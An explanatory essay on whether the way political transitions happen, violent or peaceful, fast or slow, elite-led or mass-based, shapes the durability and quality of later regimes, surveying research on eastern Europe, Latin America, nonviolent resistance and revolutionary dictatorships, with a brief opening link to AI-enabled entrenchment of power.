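# Does the way a transition is made shape what follows? Evidence from political history and what it implies for AI

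## What is the manner of a transition, and how could it leave a lasting mark?

A political transition is the period between one political or economic order and the next, when the rules are still unsettled. Hungary went through one between June 1989, when its Communist leaders began talks with the opposition, and March 1990, when voters elected a new parliament. Transitions can happen through civil war or negotiation, and they can take weeks or years. Political scientists and historians have long asked whether these differences affect the institutions that follow.

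Much of the modern work goes back to the 1980s, when the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter compared the dictatorships then giving way in southern Europe and Latin America. In *Reflections on 'Transitology'*, Schmitter looks back on that project and on the more than seventy attempts at democratisation since 1974. According to him, the field rests on the assumption that the choices people make during a transition have a lasting effect on the type of regime that emerges or on how well it performs. This is plausible but hard to test, because a country's wealth or past may shape both how it changes regime and what follows. In that case, the manner of the change would reflect those earlier conditions rather than cause the outcome.

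The same question has come up about transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, because of a worry that the results could be permanent. Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that advanced AI could compress a great deal of technological change into years or decades. It also argues that those who hold power in that period could entrench their values for far longer than any past ruler, because AI systems could enforce rules without ageing or dying.

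### Four features of manner

Scholars call the way people change a political order the mode of transition, and they have classified modes in several ways. Schmitter and Terry Karl distinguished four types by whether there was large-scale violence and whether elites or masses led: reform, revolution, pacted transition and imposed transition. In *Modes of Transition and Democratization*, Munck and Leff (1997) classified transitions by who drove them and how far those people confronted or accommodated the old rulers, and studied seven countries in South America and eastern Europe. Schemes like these combine several features in one label. To work out which features have which effects, it helps to separate four: how violent the change is, how fast it is, who decides, and how many people take part.

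The Arab uprisings that began in Tunisia varied widely in how violent they were. In Tunisia and Egypt, the regime removed its leader with little violence from below. In Libya and Syria, the ruler used armed force against protesters, and the opposition took up arms in response. Schmitter classifies Tunisia and Egypt as reforms, despite the rhetoric of the time, and places Libya and Syria closer to revolution.

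The collapse of communism in eastern Europe allows an almost controlled comparison of fast and slow transitions. In Czechoslovakia, the opposition won the decisive concessions within two weeks in late 1989. Hungary's whole transition took less than nine months by Munck and Leff's dating, and Poland's took more than two and a half years.

Transitions also differ in who decides them. In Bulgaria, younger Communists removed their leaders in a palace coup in November 1989 and opened up the system before a weak opposition could mobilise. This was close to an imposed transition, which one side dictates. Hungary had a negotiated, or pacted, transition, in which the rulers and their opponents agreed on the change. Chile falls somewhere between the two. The pressure came from outside the regime, but the opposition had to work within the constitution that General Augusto Pinochet had designed in 1980,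 beginning with a plebiscite in 1988, which it won.

Transitions differ in how inclusive they are, as Poland and Hungary show. Under Poland's roundtable agreement of April 1989, the Communists let the opposition compete for only 35 per cent of the seats in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. Hungary's talks included all the major new parties and social organisations, and led directly to fully competitive elections.

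None of these features determines the others. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria all changed without large-scale violence, yet they differed in pace and in who was in charge. Chile's opposition was a broad coalition even though the old rulers set the terms. The features may still occur together (a civil war makes wide consultation difficult), and when they do, it is difficult to say which one caused the damage.

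### What counts as a good result

Studies of transitions also differ in what they measure afterwards. Some measure durability, or how long a set of institutions survives, whatever its merit. Others measure quality, or how well those institutions protect rights, share power and serve the people under them. Still others look at economic growth or public support for the new order. The same transition can do well on one measure and badly on another, which is largely the subject of Schmitter's retrospect. None of the new democracies that he and O'Donnell first studied had suddenly returned to autocracy, but growth was not always better than under the dictators, incomes did not always become more equal, and trust in rulers often fell.

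Durability and quality can even move in opposite directions. When Chile's military rulers gave way, the opposition accepted Pinochet's right to remain army commander for eight years and then become senator for life. It also accepted nine appointed senators, a packed supreme court, and an electoral law that favoured the right and kept anyone from amending the constitution without the consent of Pinochet's supporters. Munck and Leff say Chile accepted this restricted democracy in exchange for stability. Czechoslovakia's opposition unintentionally did the reverse. It removed the old rulers and set up a fully competitive system with no such restrictions, and the state split in two in January 1993, two and a half years after the first free elections. Munck and Leff count this as a failure of democracy, though the split was peaceful and one could dispute whether the end of a state is such a failure.

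The political scientist Terry Moe gives a general reason why a lasting institution need not be a good one. In *Power and Political Institutions*, he argues that institutions may be structures of power as well as ways to cooperate for everyone's benefit, which is how theorists had tended to treat them. A structure of power is good for some people and bad for others, depending on who can impose their will, and it may last because the people it harms cannot change it. So a finding that one mode of transition produces longer-lived regimes is not, by itself, a reason to prefer that mode.

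### Critical junctures and path dependence

A few months of politics can matter decades later only if outcomes are unusually easy to change during those months and unusually hard to change afterward. Such a period is commonly called a critical juncture. Collier and Collier (1991), in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, used the term for periods of significant change that establish some directions for politics and foreclose others. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it more narrowly as a relatively short period in which people's choices are substantially more likely to affect the outcome of interest than before or after.

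In this definition, "short" means short relative to the legacy, so a decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one the next year. A juncture also belongs to a particular institution, so a crisis may remake a country's party system without changing its type of regime. A moment is still critical if leaders could have overturned the old arrangement and considered doing so, but in the end restored it. Researchers who study only the cases where something changed will overlook these near misses and draw biased conclusions. Capoccia's own work on interwar Europe therefore compared democracies that survived their crises with democracies that broke down.

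After a transition, options narrow through path dependence, in which the later states of a process depend on which early events happened to occur. Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, defines the term more strictly than writers who use it to mean little more than that history matters. The process must be highly sensitive to early events, and those events must be contingent, meaning that prior conditions do not explain them. The sequence must then continue with a kind of inertia. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), a short exposition of Mahoney's article, gives the example of the American interstate highways, where the programme favoured cars over trains in the 1950s and a financially viable passenger railway is now difficult to create.

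Mahoney describes two forms of inertia. In a self-reinforcing sequence, an institution keeps reproducing itself. In a reactive sequence, each event provokes the next, and the chain may end far from where it started, much as the repression of one student demonstration in Prague in November 1989 led to daily rallies, a general strike and the government's surrender. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, reserves the term "path dependence" for self-reinforcement, in which each step down a path makes another step in the same direction more probable because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder.

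Of Mahoney's requirements, contingency matters most for transitions. If a country's circumstances made a bloody revolution inevitable, then the bloodshed was an intermediate step between those circumstances and what followed, and avoiding it would have required changing the circumstances themselves. The manner of a transition can have an independent effect only where people could have acted differently.

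### An urn that keeps its early draws

Pierson illustrates self-reinforcement with the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. You draw a ball at random, return it, add another ball of the same colour, and repeat this many times. The chance of drawing red always equals the current share of red balls, so each red draw makes another red draw more likely.

In two draws, the probability of red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability of white twice is the same. That leaves 1/3 for one of each, so zero, one and two reds are equally likely. More generally, after *n* draws, every count of reds from 0 to *n* has probability 1/(*n* + 1). In the long run the share of red settles to a fixed value, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. That value can't be predicted from the starting urn, but the first few draws give a good deal of information about it.

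How much the early draws settle can be calculated exactly. The long-run share of red is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. After *n* draws, *n*/(*n* + 2) of that variance is settled and 2/(*n* + 2) remains. The remainder is an average, since five reds and five whites leave more open than ten reds in a row. The first draw therefore settles a third of the variance, two draws settle half, ten draws settle 10/12, and a hundred settle about 98 per cent. The thousandth draw is the same kind of event as the first, but because it comes so late, it moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

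Many processes instead recover from shocks. In Pierson's example, a sharp rise in the price of oil prompts conservation and exploration, which bring the price down again. Or suppose that 80 per cent of any departure from a country's average growth rate carries over to the next year. A shock of ten percentage points, such as a war might cause, then shrinks to about 1.1 points after ten years and 0.1 after twenty, whether it came early or late. If institutions return to their mean like this, the harm done by a violent or hurried beginning fades, but if they are more like the urn, it is permanent. The answer could well differ by outcome. An economy might recover from a civil war while the constitution that the winners wrote stays in force.

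The urn is misleading in one respect. Its balls all count the same and chance picks them, whereas Capoccia and Kelemen point out that a few powerful people usually steer political outcomes. They discuss a thought experiment by the economist Brian Arthur, in which drivers on an island choose sides of the road more or less at random until one side gets ahead and everyone follows. European countries seldom settled the question that way. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French practice to the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and beyond. Governments can also sometimes move a whole society off an established path. Pierson mentions Britain's shift to metric measures, but he considers it an easy case because it mostly required getting everyone to switch at once, and he doubts that governments will often succeed when switching is harder.

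The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected to this whole line of thought. They argued that avoidable bad paths are rare in markets, because investors who can see that another option is better in the long run have every reason to back it. Pierson thinks this argument has considerable merit for firms choosing technologies but fails for politics, where nobody can patent a constitution, where it is hard to tell which policy caused which result, and where a politician facing re-election in two years would be hurt by a reform whose benefits go to somebody else. His reply gives good reason to expect political institutions in general to be hard to change, but it does not establish that any particular transition left a mark.

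### Four channels

For the manner of a transition to leave a lasting mark, something has to carry its effects into later decades. Four carriers recur in this literature: the people left holding power, rules that are hard to change, organisations and habits formed during the struggle, and beliefs about who is entitled to rule.

Power is the most direct of them. Ferrara (2022), in *The Development of Political Institutions*, sets out Mahoney's version of the loop: an institution empowers a group, which uses its power to expand the institution, which then strengthens the group again. Small advantages at the start can become large ones. Bulgaria's Communists, who had renamed themselves Socialists, held elections in June 1990 under a law that suited the better-organised side. They won, which gave them the power to shape the 1991 constitution. Such a head start helps a party but does not guarantee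 that it will stay in power. The Socialists narrowly lost the next election, but the opposition's government collapsed after a year, and they won comfortably in 1994.

Rules can outlive the balance of power that produced them. Pierson, drawing on Moe, explains that politicians who expect their rivals to take office will often make arrangements hard to reverse, even if this also constrains themselves. Pinochet did this deliberately with his electoral law. Haste can have the same effect by accident. Czechoslovakia's opposition kept the Communist constitution for the time being because rewriting it would have slowed things down, and that constitution gave Czechs and Slovaks each a veto over constitutional change. When relations between the two nations reached a crisis, the veto produced deadlock. Schmitter uses the term "birth defects" for improvised arrangements that accumulate, set precedents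 and end up in permanent law. In Poland, the roundtable negotiators created a presidency with ill-defined powers as a foothold for the Communist leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski. In 1990 the office passed to Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the opposition movement Solidarity, and its ill-defined powers caused years of conflict between president and parliament.

Organisations persist because they are hard to start and because people join what they expect others to join. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than one per cent of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it at the end of the twentieth century. A sample of all associations would look less durable, because the study covers only those that grew large.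 For the same reasons, an army raised to win a civil war or a union movement built through strikes could still shape politics long after the original conflict is over.

But the organisations involved in a transition do not always last, and an easy victory seems to weaken them. Argentina's alliance of opposition parties began to fall apart within months of the military's defeat in the Falklands war in 1982, because it no longer faced a serious opponent. The former allies then could not agree on a new constitution. Czechoslovakia's two anti-communist movements had both dissolved by the end of 1991. Munck and Leff argue that Chile's coalition held together because the old right remained a threat.

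These seven countries were observed for at most fourteen years after their transitions. Their cases show that the channels can operate, but not how often or for how long. Munck and Leff acknowledged that the previous ten years of debate had not settled whether modes of transition matter at all.

Beliefs about legitimacy are the hardest channel to observe. In Mahoney's account, as Ferrara relays it, the institution that wins out early sets the standard by which people judge legitimacy, so it looks more proper each year it lasts. Pierson adds a psychological reason: politics is hard to interpret, so people accept information that fits their existing picture and filter out the rest. A bad start could likewise feed lasting doubts about an institution's legitimacy. Many Poles saw the Sejm of 1989, with its reserved seats, as unfit to write a constitution, and Wałęsa could use that against it.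 In Bulgaria each side excused its own breaches of democratic procedure by pointing to the other's. Yet the new democracies in Schmitter's survey survived even though their citizens were, in his words, "more cynical than civic". Public belief may therefore matter less for whether a regime survives than for how well it governs, and survival may depend instead on the beliefs of the few people in a position to overthrow it.

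## Do democracies born in violence fare worse?

Few democracies are born in violence, so evidence on how they fare is limited. Much of the research relies on a database by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, which separates armed resistance campaigns from nonviolent campaigns of mass strikes, boycotts and demonstrations. Chenoweth and Stephan found that democracy followed only 5 per cent of 218 violent campaigns (cited in Lambach, Bayer and colleagues, *Nonviolent Resistance and Democratic Consolidation*, 2020). Armed victors have more often founded dictatorships, some of them very durable.

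Nonviolent campaigns lead to democracy more often than armed ones. *Fresh carnations or all thorn, no rose?* (Celestino and Gleditsch, 2013) finds that a nonviolent campaign in an autocracy raises the odds of a democratic transition, but finds little sign that an armed one does. Waging Nonviolence's *Lessons building democracy after nonviolent revolutions* (2018) reports that of 78 political transitions started by nonviolent resistance, 60 (77 per cent) ended in at least a minimal democracy. This figure isn't comparable with the 5 per cent, because it leaves out protest movements that never started a transition, while the 5 per cent includes armed campaigns that governments defeated. A fairer comparison is with transitions that began in other ways, and the article reports that nonviolent ones did much better than those too.

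There are few violent cases from which to judge how democracies fare once they exist. Bethke and Pinckney (2019), in *Non-violent resistance and the quality of democracy*, identified 101 democracies that replaced autocracies between 1945 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns drove 41 of these transitions and armed campaigns drove four. In the other 56, elites liberalised from above without a resistance campaign. The study counted only campaigns that aimed to change the regime or its policies and were active in the year of the transition or the year before. This excludes wars of secession and wars against occupiers, which may partly explain why there are so few violent cases.

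Four cases are too few to estimate much from, so Bethke and Pinckney put them in one group with the 56. Their comparison is therefore mostly between mass movements and elites, and only slightly between peace and war. Other researchers have more violent cases to study because they ask whether people were dying in a civil conflict at the time of the transition, regardless of who was driving the transition.

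### How long they last

*The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance* (Bayer, Bethke and Lambach, 2016) examines whether a nonviolent campaign during the transition makes the resulting democracy last longer. Comparing average lifespans would be misleading because many democracies are still in place when the data end. Leaving them out would discard the most durable cases, and treating the last year of data as their end would understate how long they last. A survival model avoids both mistakes by estimating, for each year, the risk that a democracy which has lasted until then will break down. A country that is still democratic in the final year counts as having survived up to that point, with no assumption about when its democracy will end.

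Small differences in yearly risk add up. If, for illustration, 5 per cent of the surviving democracies broke down each year, half would be gone within 14 years. At 2 per cent, it would take about 34 years.

Countries where people can organise peaceful mass protest may be countries where democracy would have lasted anyway. To address this, Bayer and colleagues used propensity score matching, which uses a country's measured circumstances to estimate how likely it was to have a nonviolent campaign, then compares countries with similar likelihoods. They found that democracies with a nonviolent campaign during the transition survived substantially longer than those without one. However, matching can only balance what researchers have measured, and a country's political culture before the transition is hard to measure.

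Survival is also a modest standard, because a democracy can last for decades without the ruling party giving up office. The political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed a harder test, under which a democracy is consolidated once power has changed hands peacefully through elections twice. Lambach and colleagues report that nonviolent resistance makes a country more likely to pass this test. A nonviolent start does not clearly help a country reach its first peaceful handover, but it substantially raises the probability of a second among democracies that have already had one.

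This result is mixed, and the evidence for the encouraging part is weaker. Countries that reach a first handover are a selected group, and those with nonviolent origins may differ from the others in ways unrelated to how they began. The test is also rough, because a country would fail it if a popular party kept winning fair elections for a long time.

### Civil liberties after violent transitions

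*Democratization and Civil Liberties* (Cervellati, Fortunato and Sunde, 2011) provides the most direct evidence on violence. It begins with a model of a society divided into an elite, which owns the land and natural resources, and everyone else. Whichever side controls the state can take part of the other side's income, but doing so damages the economy. The alternative is a social contract in which both sides have a political voice and redistribution is limited and does not damage the economy.

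If the two sides fight, each wins with a probability equal to its share of national income. An elite that makes up a tenth of the population and earns nine times as much per head as everyone else has half the income, so it wins half the time. If it earns only three times as much, it wins one time in four. In the model, economic development makes skills more valuable relative to land, so inequality falls and the elite's position weakens. What happens next depends on how large the elite is:

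- A small elite fights to keep power. If it loses, it still refuses the contract, because it is so much richer than everyone else that sharing income would cost it more than being exploited. The majority therefore takes over the state and exploits it in turn, which gives the country elections but poor civil liberties.
- A middle-sized elite also fights, but if it loses, both sides prefer a social contract to further exploitation.
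- A large elite eventually gives up power without a fight. It has to divide the proceeds of exploitation among more people, and once inequality is low enough, it does better under the contract.

Cervellati and colleagues conclude from this that the type of transition is of primary importance for the democracy that follows. I think their model supports a weaker claim.

In this model, the size of the elite determines whether people fight and, among those who fight, whether liberties follow. If a small elite somehow gave up power without bloodshed, it would still have the same reason to reject the contract. Violence is therefore partly a symptom of the conditions that produce bad democracies.

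The statistical evidence covers 173 countries from 1972 to 2003, including 61 lasting transitions to democracy. The outcome is Freedom House's civil liberties index, which runs from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). A transition counts as violent if the country had a civil conflict with more than 25 battle deaths in that year or the year before. Cervellati and colleagues then estimate an equation of this form for each country and year:

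civil liberties = δ × democracy + ζ × violent democracy + country effect + year effect + controls

The "democracy" variable switches from 0 to 1 at the transition and stays there, and "violent democracy" does the same only where the transition was violent. The country effect removes anything constant about a country, such as its geography, and the year effect removes worldwide trends. The coefficient δ then measures the change after a peaceful transition, relative to countries that had no transition in the same years, and ζ measures how much that change differs when the transition was violent. This is a difference-in-differences design because it compares changes instead of levels.

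Before their transitions, the two groups had almost the same average score. Afterwards, liberties improved by about 1.5 points in the peaceful group and about half a point in the violent group, and the gap remained ten years later. A gap of about one point is substantial, roughly half a standard deviation on this index. These are raw averages, but the regressions also show a gap, including when they control for income and for conflict in each individual year, so later fighting does not fully explain it.

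The amount of violence matters. When Cervellati and colleagues switched to Freedom House's four-level measure of violence, transitions with little or some violence improved liberties about as much as entirely peaceful ones. Only highly violent transitions showed a much weaker improvement. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that credits nonviolent discipline itself, and it suggests that riots and street clashes do far less damage than war.

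The sample includes only democracies that lasted at least five years, so if violence tends to end new democracies quickly, the worst cases are missing and the true harm is larger than estimated. But the estimate could also overstate the harm. Cervellati and colleagues found that countries with more income inequality before the transition were more likely to have a violent one, and country fixed effects can't rule out that liberties in those countries would have improved more slowly even without violence.

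Bethke and Pinckney object that the peaceful group mixes mass movements with liberalisation by elites. Their own study, which combines matching with difference-in-differences, separates out the movements. On a democracy index from 0 to 1, both groups averaged about 0.32 the year before the transition. A year after it, democracies that came from nonviolent campaigns averaged 0.65 and the others 0.51, and a substantial gap remained after five years. Most of the gap came from freedom of expression and association. Voting rights and the election of officials hardly differed, since nearly every new democracy scores well on those. *How civil resistance improves inclusive democracy* looks beyond such formal rules and argues that civil resistance also makes the later democracy more inclusive, using Uruguay's campaign from below as an example.

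### What carries the effect

Bayer and colleagues attribute the longer survival to how nonviolent movements organise themselves. A movement that needs students, workers and priests to strike together has to bargain with all of them, and its members may take the habit of bargaining into government. Bethke and Pinckney give the example of Czechoslovakia in 1989, where Václav Havel and other leaders met daily, gave every group a say and decided only by consensus. They add that such movements probably attract people who already like to work this way.

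Lambach and colleagues looked for these habits in six democracies. Two came from nonviolent resistance (Benin and Chile), two from armed struggle (Namibia and El Salvador) and two from reform at the top (Cape Verde and Paraguay). Markus Bayer did fieldwork in the African countries, and the Latin American studies relied on documents and interviews.

The case studies contain no evidence that a culture of compromise carried over from the movements into democratic politics. Some veterans of the movements entered politics and defended democracy from inside, but the examples were mostly anecdotal. Training in protest did not seem to matter much either, because the people who later took to the streets to protect democracy were typically a new generation.

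Lambach and colleagues found explanations that had less to do with character. Nonviolent movements removed the old rulers without putting another dominant force in their place. The people who wrote the new rules could not be sure who would benefit from them, so they had reason to limit the executive. Later protesters could also draw on the memory of these movements. In Benin, strikes and demonstrations forced President Mathieu Kérékou to call a National Conference, which produced a new constitution. Crowds protested under the slogan "don't touch my constitution" when Kérékou's supporters floated a third term before the 2006 election, and again when his successor tried to get around the term limit ten years later.

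Bayer, Bethke and Dressler (2017) tested part of this account with data on civil society organisations, such as unions, churches and campaign groups, for up to eight years after 101 transitions. Where a nonviolent campaign had driven the change, these organisations stayed more independent of the government and suffered less repression throughout. Governments also consulted them more, but that difference mostly disappeared after four years. Participation in them was never much higher. Legal protections therefore lasted longer than the movement's influence on policy, which suggests that rules carried the effects of the transition forward more than habits did in these cases.

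Armed movements often leave behind a different kind of organisation. In Namibia, the liberation movement SWAPO forced independent unions and civic groups to join its ranks and put national independence ahead of their own goals. Bayer, Bethke and Dressler say that armed movements typically keep this control after the transition so that an opposition cannot organise. El Salvador turned out differently because its war ended in peace talks between the government and the rebels. The rebels could not fill the army with their own people, and most of those who joined the security forces went into the police. How a war ends may therefore matter as much as whether there was one.

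The state's forces change too. Civil War Paths' *The Long-term Consequences of Violent Vs. Nonviolent Rebellion* compares Nepal's protests of 1990 with the Maoist insurgency that began six years later. The government killed protesters in 1990, but its response to the insurgency was much larger.

It armed the police and later sent in the army, and the decade of war brought an estimated 13,000 combat deaths and at least 2,000 unlawful executions. Soldiers can also undermine a peaceful transition. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* examines 36 nonviolent revolts that changed a regime after 1945, and argues that democracy was a less likely outcome when the military played a larger and more open part.

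The six case studies can't show that violent origins make a democracy worse, because Lambach and colleagues chose only countries where democracy was consolidating, such as Namibia and El Salvador. The book's opening comparison of Benin, Liberia and Guinea-Bissau, all in West Africa, is more revealing. In Liberia, a rebellion began in 1989, and the first of two wars killed between 150,000 and 250,000 people in a population of about three million. Its democracy dates from elections held under United Nations supervision in 2005 and was still standing when the book came out. In Guinea-Bissau, the ruling party introduced elections from above in 1994, but a civil war followed in 1998 and successful coups in 2003, 2009 and 2012. Guinea-Bissau's democracy, which began without a war, was the least durable of the three. That is no reason to choose Liberia's route, but the comparison does show that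 a peaceful beginning offers little protection when the old elite keeps its power and the public has no part in the change.

These findings are also less independent than the number of publications suggests. Bethke wrote or co-wrote four of the publications and Bayer three, and the publications draw largely on the same transitions up to 2006.

### A favourable period that may be over

That cut-off matters because nonviolent campaigns have since become much less successful. By Chenoweth's count, over 65 per cent achieved their goals in the 1990s, but only 34 per cent did after 2010. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this decline was more than chance. It covers mass campaigns for democracy from 1900 to 2019 and allows the effect to change from year to year, whereas earlier studies estimated one average effect for the whole period.

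Mobilisation made a transition to democracy more likely only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, and most strongly just before 2000. There was no detectable effect before or after that period. Primarily violent campaigns showed no association with democratisation in any period. For most of the twentieth century, protest made a ruler more likely to fall, but before the 1980s what followed was often a coup attempt and seldom democracy. Since about 2010, protest has no longer been linked even to rulers' removal.

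The pattern does not depend on a few famous cases. Dahl and colleagues recoded randomly chosen successes from the peak years as failures, and had to change more than 20 before the peak flattened noticeably. The recent decline is somewhat more fragile, since about ten more successes after 2010 would have removed much of it. The researchers could not explain the change by where the campaigns took place, what the movements were like or how harshly governments responded. They suspect it has more to do with the incentives of rulers and elites, and with an international environment that once favoured democracy.

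If so, some of what researchers have attributed to nonviolence may be due to the decades in which it was most common. International conditions favoured a democracy founded in 1990 however it began, and matching countries on their own wealth and history would not fully account for that. But Dahl and colleagues studied how democracies begin, not how long they last. The existing survival studies end too early to show whether the few democracies that protesters have won since 2010 will outlast others.

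## Why have violent revolutions founded such durable dictatorships?

Armed movements founded some of the longest-lived dictatorships of the past century. Communists ruled the Soviet Union for 74 years and have ruled China since 1949. In *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Levitsky and Way (2022) argue that such regimes last so long because their radicalism provokes wars. The book's statistics come from *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020), a study of 355 autocracies since 1900.

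Levitsky and Way count only twenty autocracies born of social revolution. Their book's opening chapter, *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, limits the term to cases in which a mass movement from outside the state overthrows the old regime by force, the old army and police collapse, and the new rulers then try to remake society. This excludes Gamal Nasser's takeover in Egypt, which state officials led, and the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe, which were mostly peaceful and usually left the army intact. It also excludes Uganda, where rebels fought their way to power in 1986 but did not try to transform society radically.

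About 71 per cent of the revolutionary regimes survived for thirty years or more, against 19 per cent of other autocracies. If the risk of collapse were constant, these figures would mean that about 1.1 per cent of surviving revolutionary regimes collapsed each year, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. Wealth and oil do not explain the gap, since Lachapelle and colleagues estimate that revolutionary regimes had about a quarter of the yearly risk of other autocracies with similar income, growth, population and oil production.

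### How weak regimes grew strong

Levitsky and Way attribute this durability to what Mahoney calls a reactive sequence, which begins with the new regime's weakness. Revolutionaries can usually take power only when the old state has fallen apart, so they inherit no working army or police. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside Russia's major cities.

Most new rulers in that position look for allies. In newly independent Indonesia, Sukarno tried to bring nationalists, Marxists and religious conservatives into one coalition. The Bolsheviks instead abolished private property and repudiated Russia's foreign debts. Levitsky and Way attribute this recklessness largely to ideology, since leaders who cared only about keeping power would have been unlikely to take such risks.

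Radical measures make enemies who fight back. The Bolsheviks soon faced a civil war against the White armies, which Britain, France, Japan and the United States supported. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. Where the regime survived, the war left it with three "pillars": a cohesive elite, a strong and loyal security apparatus, and a society without rival centres of power. Dictatorships commonly fall to a split at the top, a military coup or mass protest, and each pillar guards against one of these.

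The Soviet elite held together because its members felt under siege. Leon Trotsky, a war hero whom many saw as the natural successor when Lenin fell ill, despised Stalin. Yet he pledged loyalty to Stalin's ruling group even after it had shut him out, because he and other dissidents feared the Western powers. The army was loyal because the Bolsheviks had built it and placed party officials at every level. It did not challenge Stalin even when he purged 90 per cent of its top officers in 1937 and 1938. The civil war had also allowed the Bolsheviks to wipe out rival socialist parties and what remained of the landowning class.

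The German invasion of June 1941 tested all this. Stalin had ignored repeated warnings of an attack, and the Red Army was disintegrating. By one account, when a few other leaders went to see Stalin at his country house, he seemed to expect them to arrest him. They kept him in power, and the regime lasted another half century.

In Vietnam, much of the fighting came before the revolutionaries took over. The Communists founded their own army in the 1940s and destroyed rival nationalist and religious organisations during the war against France, so they had no major challengers left when they gained control of the north in 1954. No one in the party leadership defected during the war against the United States, and the party still rules.

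The pillars weaken with age. The Soviet leadership used open force against protesters much less from the mid-1960s, once the founding generation had died, and in the late 1980s it struggled to get the army to suppress protests at all. Surveillance seems to last longer, because it depends less on the convictions of the people who run it.

### Revolutions that died young or compromised

The same recklessness can also bring a revolutionary government down. The Khmer Rouge took over Cambodia in 1975 and provoked a war with Vietnam, which drove them from power in 1979. Their elite had not split, even during Pol Pot's massive purges, but cohesion gives little protection against a stronger army. Revolutionary governments in Finland (1918), Hungary (1919) and Afghanistan (2001) also fell to military defeat. All four were small states exposed to foreign intervention, though Levitsky and Way acknowledge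 that four cases are too few to generalise from.

In Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, the revolutionaries began radical reforms and then scaled them back to avoid conflict. This kept them safe at first but left them with divided elites, less reliable armies and surviving rivals. The military overthrew Bolivia's regime after twelve years and Guinea-Bissau's after twenty-five, the only two of the twenty regimes to fall that way. Algeria's survived, but it went through palace coups and a civil war.

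These three cases suggest what happens to a revolution without a counter-revolutionary war. But their leaders also lacked the shared ideology that united the Bolsheviks, and that alone could have made them more likely to fall out. Mexico helps separate the two explanations. Its revolutionaries had no shared ideology either, but they fought a long civil war, and their regime lasted 85 years. Nicaragua fits the theory less well. The Sandinistas came through a civil war with a loyal army and hardly any defections, yet they lost power after eleven years. Levitsky and Way point out that the Catholic Church had kept its ability to mobilise people against them.

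### How strong is the evidence?

*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* includes only 18 revolutionary regimes in its main statistical analysis, because those in Finland and Hungary collapsed too quickly to enter the dataset. It follows regimes to 2015, and five of the 18 fell before reaching thirty years. Adding Finland and Hungary lowers the thirty-year survival rate from 71 per cent to about 64 per cent, still far above the 19 per cent for non-revolutionary regimes.

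With so few cases, a handful of very old regimes could account for the whole result. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore removed the six longest-lived, one after another: Mexico, the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Algeria. Even without all six, the remaining revolutionary regimes had less than half the yearly risk of breaking down that other autocracies had. But when the analysis also controls for the type of regime, such as party or military rule, removing four regimes is enough to make the difference statistically insignificant.

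This test is harsh because it keeps only the failures. Controlling for party rule may also hide part of the effect if revolutions produce strong ruling parties. Cuba supports that view, because Fidel Castro established the Communist Party six years after taking power. Even so, much of the evidence comes from a few famous countries.

The definition could also make revolutionary regimes look more durable than they are. It counts rulers as revolutionary only once they have begun to remake society, so it leaves out any who fell before then. Levitsky and Way checked all 219 autocratic leaders who held power for at least a day but less than a year and found only two revolutionary governments, the Finnish and Hungarian ones, so many such omissions are unlikely. But the definition also combines violence with radical aims and a collapsed state, so the 71 per cent figure does not isolate the effect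 of violence. Levitsky and Way think that violent takeovers without radical aims, like Uganda's, often produce robust regimes too, but not such extraordinarily durable ones.

War may also destroy fragile regimes without strengthening the others. Suppose half of new revolutionary regimes are sturdy and half are fragile, and war destroys the fragile ones. The survivors would last a long time even though war had not made them stronger. This could explain why regimes that survived a war look stronger than those that avoided one. It can't explain why revolutionary regimes outlast other autocracies, because the figures for revolutionary regimes include ones that war destroyed, such as those in Cambodia and Afghanistan.

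Levitsky and Way's best evidence against this is that some regimes visibly gained strength under threat. Cuba's army grew from 5,000 poorly equipped soldiers to 300,000 as the government prepared for an American invasion. But Cuba may be unusual. Lachapelle and colleagues studied army size relative to population in six revolutionary countries. They compared each country with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other countries that resembled it before its revolution. Over roughly the next decade, Cuba's army was much larger than its synthetic control's, and Rwanda's was slightly larger. The armies of China, Iran, Nicaragua and Cambodia were on average no larger than their controls', although the match was poor for China and Cambodia.

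The evidence for loyalty is better than the evidence for size. In a given year, revolutionary regimes were about 40 per cent less likely than other autocracies to face a coup attempt.

Finally, some earlier condition might cause both revolution and durable rule. Levitsky and Way reply that revolutions typically follow from weak states, defeat in war or a ruler who has weakened the state's institutions, all of which normally shorten a dictatorship's life. This is a good answer about countries but a less convincing one about the movements themselves, because a party disciplined enough to win a long guerrilla war, as in China or Vietnam, may already have had what it needed to rule for decades. The Bolsheviks are better evidence that revolution itself makes rule durable, since their party was quarrelsome and loosely disciplined when it took power.

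### What the durability cost

None of these regimes needed to govern well to last. The Soviet regime outlived the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33, and the Chinese regime outlived the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialisation, which ended in mass starvation. The pillars help to explain this, because people cannot remove the leaders responsible for a disaster when the ruling party controls the army and has destroyed every independent organisation. Revolutionary governments were also nearly twice as likely as others to be involved in a war.

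Violence can therefore make a political order last without making it good, much as Moe's view of institutions as structures of power would predict. Levitsky and Way accept that a revolution may help democracy in the very long run by destroying classes that stood in its way, as the sociologist Barrington Moore argued about France. But all twenty regimes they identified began as dictatorships.

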